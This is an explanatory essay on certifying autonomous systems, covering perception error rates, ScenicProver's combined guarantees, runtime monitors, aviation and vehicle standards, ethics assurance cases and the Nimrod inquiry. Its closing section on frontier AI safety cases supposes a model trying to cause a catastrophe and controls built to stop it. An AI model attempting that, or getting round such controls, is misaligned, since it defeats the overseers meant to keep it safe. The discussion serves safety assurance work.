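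Some of these errors are harmless. If the planner wrongly adds "airport hardware" to the label for the right turn, the agent still turns left, because the right turn already risks hitting a person. But if the planner leaves "people" off that label, the agent turns right, towards the member of staff. The 97% is therefore a lower limit on how often the agent makes the choice it would have made with correct labels.

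The labels may also go wrong together, for instance when sunlight blinds the camera. This does no extra damage when all three labels have to be right. They are all correct at least 97% of the time however their errors are related, and 99% of the time if they always fail together. Failing together does matter when one detector is a backup for another. If each misses 1% of pedestrians, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases when their errors are independent, but once in 100 when they always fail together. An assurance case that relies on redundancy therefore needs the evidence of independence that Butler and Finelli found so hard to get.

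An error rate also doesn't measure the consequences of the errors. Farrell and colleagues point out that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may matter far less than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign. Suppose one program misreads 1 in 100 give-way signs, but only 1 in 20 of those mistakes is reading it as a speed limit sign. Another program misreads 1 in 200, always as a speed limit sign. The second program makes half as many mistakes but is ten times as likely to make the dangerous one.

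In another of their examples, a system recognises a person in a picture on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. The detection is correct, but a mistake arises between components because the next one treats every detected person as physically present.

In 2019, Farrell and colleagues tried to summarise the rover's evidence in a single score. Three kinds of method and four components make 12 combinations. Nine were suitable, so they gave a confidence of 75%. They presented this as a first idea that needed more work. The score depends on how many combinations are suitable, not on the results, so it would be the same if the vision system missed half the rocks. It would also rise to 78% if the engineers left the hardware interface out of the table.

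### Adding proofs to test results

ScenicProver, the tool that Vin and colleagues applied to the emergency braking system with three distance sensors, produces a more meaningful number. For each piece of evidence, it gives a minimum probability that a contract holds and a level of confidence in that minimum. A valid proof gives a probability of 1. For a test, the tool runs many simulated episodes and calculates the minimum from the number of successes. For an assumption, the engineer enters both figures.

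When two contracts both have to hold, ScenicProver adds their minimum probabilities and subtracts 1, then multiplies their confidence levels. If the brakes meet their contract at least 99% of the time and the sensors at least 98%, both with 99.9% confidence, the combined minimum is 97% with 99.8% confidence. Adding the probabilities this way is valid even if brake and sensor failures are related, but multiplying the confidence levels requires the evidence about each to be independent. Two sets of tests that use the same faulty simulator would violate that requirement.

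In the case study, a proof covered the 35% of simulated conditions where the radar and laser guarantees both applied, so the tool spent all its simulation time on the other 65%. Vin and colleagues also assumed that full braking would slow the car as expected at least 99% of the time. After eight hours of simulation, the tool could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of episodes. Without the sensor guarantees, the same amount of simulation gave 91.55%, a figure the tool had passed within 15 minutes when it used them.

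A repeat of the experiment used a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. Proofs and assumptions covered 53% of the conditions, and the guarantee after eight hours was 99.81% instead of 99.61%.

This is an advance over a count of methods, although the totals don't show the large differences between conditions. The braking figures imply that the sensors were accurate in at least 95.6% of all episodes. Since the proof accounts for 35 percentage points of that, the minimum for the tested conditions is about 93%. In a place where it nearly always rains, the guarantee for the whole car would fall to roughly 92%. The 35% also depends on manufacturers meeting their specifications. If the radar does not meet its specification in tunnels, the proof remains valid but no longer applies there, and simulation in the other conditions would not reveal this.

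Vin and colleagues simplified both examples and acknowledge that the guarantees apply only to the simulated systems. Even so, the tool prints the whole argument as a tree, so a regulator can see which figures come from tests and which an engineer simply entered.

### Checking the same requirement three times

*IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) derives every check from one model of the requirements, so that different methods check the same property. For a ground robot, its tools attempt a proof, estimate failure rates from simulations, and generate monitors that raise an alarm if the robot violates a requirement in use. A design has to pass all three. However, a mistake in a shared requirement appears in every check derived from it.

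Luckcuck and colleagues likewise translate the contracts into monitors. They let engineers choose how to verify each component and do not require a formal link between the contract and the test or proof, so the monitor serves as a second check on the earlier verification.

A case study in the workshop report shows why this is useful. A spacecraft has to grasp a piece of debris with a robotic arm, and its engineers wrote 20 requirements on things like the contact point and the force. The monitors could detect faults that the engineers injected. The physical tests also revealed hardware limitations that affected requirements that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

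### What approval bodies ask for

Fisher and colleagues stress that certification is a legal rather than scientific assessment. Regulators rely on standards for guidance on showing compliance, though Fisher and colleagues note that many existing standards are not used by any regulator.

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the main standard for conventional aviation software. It sorts software into five levels by the worst consequence of a failure. At the higher levels, developers have to trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests. A supplement, DO-333, lets them use formal proofs in place of some tests, so a proof about a stored plan can already count as evidence. A neural network fits this process badly because developers can trace the code that multiplies its weights to a requirement, but not the values of the individual weights.

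The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this with "learning assurance". Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test the trained model on separate data. They then check that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's hardware. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not aircraft that select their own targets. Grosvenor and colleagues report that two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, are still developing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation.

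ASTM F3269 applies the Simplex architecture's approach to aircraft. The standard separates assured functions from unassured ones, so an untested set of rules belongs in the same category as a neural network.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers dangers caused by faults, such as a broken sensor, and ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate. ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and it requires developers to shrink both hazardous groups. They can shrink the known group by changing the design, but they have to find the unknown scenarios first. A pedestrian trapped under a robotaxi was one of these unknown scenarios until October 2023. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to artificial intelligence, with requirements for data, training and the assurance argument.

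The United Nations regulates vehicles more directly, because many countries apply its rules when they approve new models. Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Part of the test is whether a competent and careful human driver could avoid the collision. The broader regulation on automated driving relies heavily on the manufacturer's safety case and on audits of how the company manages safety.

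| Document | Status | Separate treatment of learned parts | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | in use since 2011 | no | no |
| EASA guidance | published in 2024; formal proposal followed in 2025 | yes | yes, as a separate assessment |
| SAE/EUROCAE standard | in development | yes | not its subject |
| ASTM F3269 | current version from 2021 | no, it separates assured from unassured functions | no |
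| ISO 21448 | published in 2022 | no, though it covers failures typical of learned perception | no |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | published in 2024 | yes | no, it concerns safety |
| UN rules on automated driving | Regulation 157 in force since 2021; vote on the broader regulation scheduled for June 2026 | no | no ranking of unavoidable harms |

The ethics assessment in EASA's guidance draws on the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI and includes questions about human oversight, privacy and fairness, among other topics. It does not specify how an aircraft should choose between hitting runway lights and hitting a person.

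German law comes closer. Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless cars to give human life the highest priority when they cannot avoid all harm. It also forbids them to weigh one person's life against another's based on personal characteristics. The first requirement is a ranking like Ethan's, so engineers could verify that an agent follows it. A written ranking can easily satisfy the second by leaving out age and sex, but a learned detector could still undermine it by recognising adults more reliably than children, even if nobody had decided to treat them differently.

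Grosvenor and colleagues argue that official guidance on aviation, nuclear power and space is converging on a common pattern for safety-critical AI. The pattern has five elements: a validated reference that makes the final decision, an independent check on every consequential action, explicit handling of unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty, a human who can override the system, and a documented life cycle. They sell a system built on this pattern, and acknowledge that their sources range from research papers to a proposed rule. The pattern is sensible for keeping a machine within agreed limits, but it helps much less on the runway, where every option crosses a limit and a human may not have time to intervene.

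### Certifying rules and principles separately

Fisher and colleagues propose a framework that accommodates such choices by dividing an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles low-level control, such as operating the unmanned aircraft's brakes. The rules layer follows explicit regulations, such as the Rules of the Air. The principles layer decides what to do when rules conflict or do not apply, such as when the aircraft must choose what to hit.

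The layers follow the way people have handed control to machines. Someone with a hammer controls the tool, knows the rule against using it as a weapon, and decides whether to break that rule to defend their family. A self-driving car takes over controlling the vehicle and following the rules. A fully autonomous system would also decide whether to break a rule.

This division lets a regulator ask for different evidence about each layer, such as tests of the reactions and proofs that the agent follows the rules and applies its principles in the right order. Fisher and colleagues also want regulators to consider why a system acted as it did. A car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit in its memory needs a different correction from one that speeds because it believes this is the only way to avoid an accident. A BDI agent's beliefs would show the reason, but a network that converts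 images directly into steering commands has no separate layers to inspect.

Someone still has to supply the framework's principles. Fisher and colleagues mention that German courts did not allow drivers to break the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation. A car that broke the limit to save someone could therefore follow its designers' principles and still break the law, and engineers cannot resolve that conflict by proving more about the car.

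### An assurance case for ethics

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023), in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, adapt the assurance case to the question of whether using a system is ethically acceptable. An assurance case usually starts with a claim such as "the aircraft is acceptably safe at this airport". Engineers divide it into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough for a test, proof or inspection to support. In the ethical version, the smaller claims concern the system's benefits, its risks, and its effects on people's control over their own lives. These are connected by a claim about justice, that the benefits and burdens are fairly distributed among everyone affected, and transparency supports the whole argument.

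Applying this to the unmanned aircraft would bring in people whom the proofs about Ethan leave out. The operator saves the cost of a pilot, and customers may get cheaper deliveries. The staff member on the airfield gets neither benefit but bears some of the risk, perhaps without agreeing to it. A proof that the agent always turns towards the lights would support one small claim about risk to people. The engineers would also need evidence about how often the planner leaves people off its labels, whether the staff know about the risk, and what they get in return.

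This is a better question than whether the agent follows its ranking, because an aircraft can have a correct ranking and still be flying where it should not. The answer is also harder to check, because two reviewers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the distribution is fair. They can use the argument pattern to find where they disagree, but it has no procedure for settling the disagreement, as a model checker has for deciding whether a formula holds.

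### Good arguments with poor evidence

An assurance case can have a clear structure and still be wrong. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who wrote it had missed the danger that caused the fire and had left many of the hazards they listed unresolved. They were collecting support for a conclusion they already held. Haddon-Cave blamed the flaws in the case partly on a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years.

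Assuming that stored plans are ethical by default invites the same mistake. An author who believes this will look for evidence that the plans follow the rules, and will easily find it. The structure of the argument gives the author no reason to ask whether a vehicle following the pull-over rule could drag someone along the road.

Software can catch some defects. ScenicProver checks that each step follows from the ones below it, and the proof assistant Lean rejects invalid proofs. These checks matter more as language models do more of the work. Vin and colleagues had Claude Code write the proofs for the drone example in a few minutes, whereas the handwritten proofs for the car took a long time. But software cannot tell whether a claim such as "full braking works 99% of the time" is based on measurement.

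*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes a project in which engineers began by analysing what could go wrong with an inspection rover, using a tool for building assurance cases. They then derived 28 requirements from the design and the hazards, wrote them in a formal notation and verified them with two tools. Starting with the hazards makes it harder to choose only the properties that are easy to prove, although the analysis can still miss a hazard. A regulator can reduce that risk by paying a separate team to look for a situation in which every piece of evidence is true and the aircraft still hurts someone.

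Farrell and colleagues expect templates for evidence within ten years, reusable patterns for assurance cases in ten to twenty years, and broad acceptance by regulators in more than twenty.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should produce a safety case before they begin a frontier training run, which trains a model at or beyond the limit of current capabilities. Engineers making a case for an aircraft can test the finished brakes, measure how often they fail, and limit the case to certain runways and weather. Before a training run, by contrast, the model does not exist, so the evidence has to come from earlier models, forecasts of the new model's capabilities, and tests of the security around it. The case also cannot be limited to a list of conditions, because people will use a general-purpose model for tasks that nobody has listed.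 *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes arguments that developers could make, including that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that controls would stop it even if it tried. The second argument resembles runtime assurance and is easier to test in advance, since engineers can attack the controls using existing models. But nobody has equations for what a more capable model might try, comparable to those an aircraft monitor uses to calculate how far the aircraft can travel in the next second.
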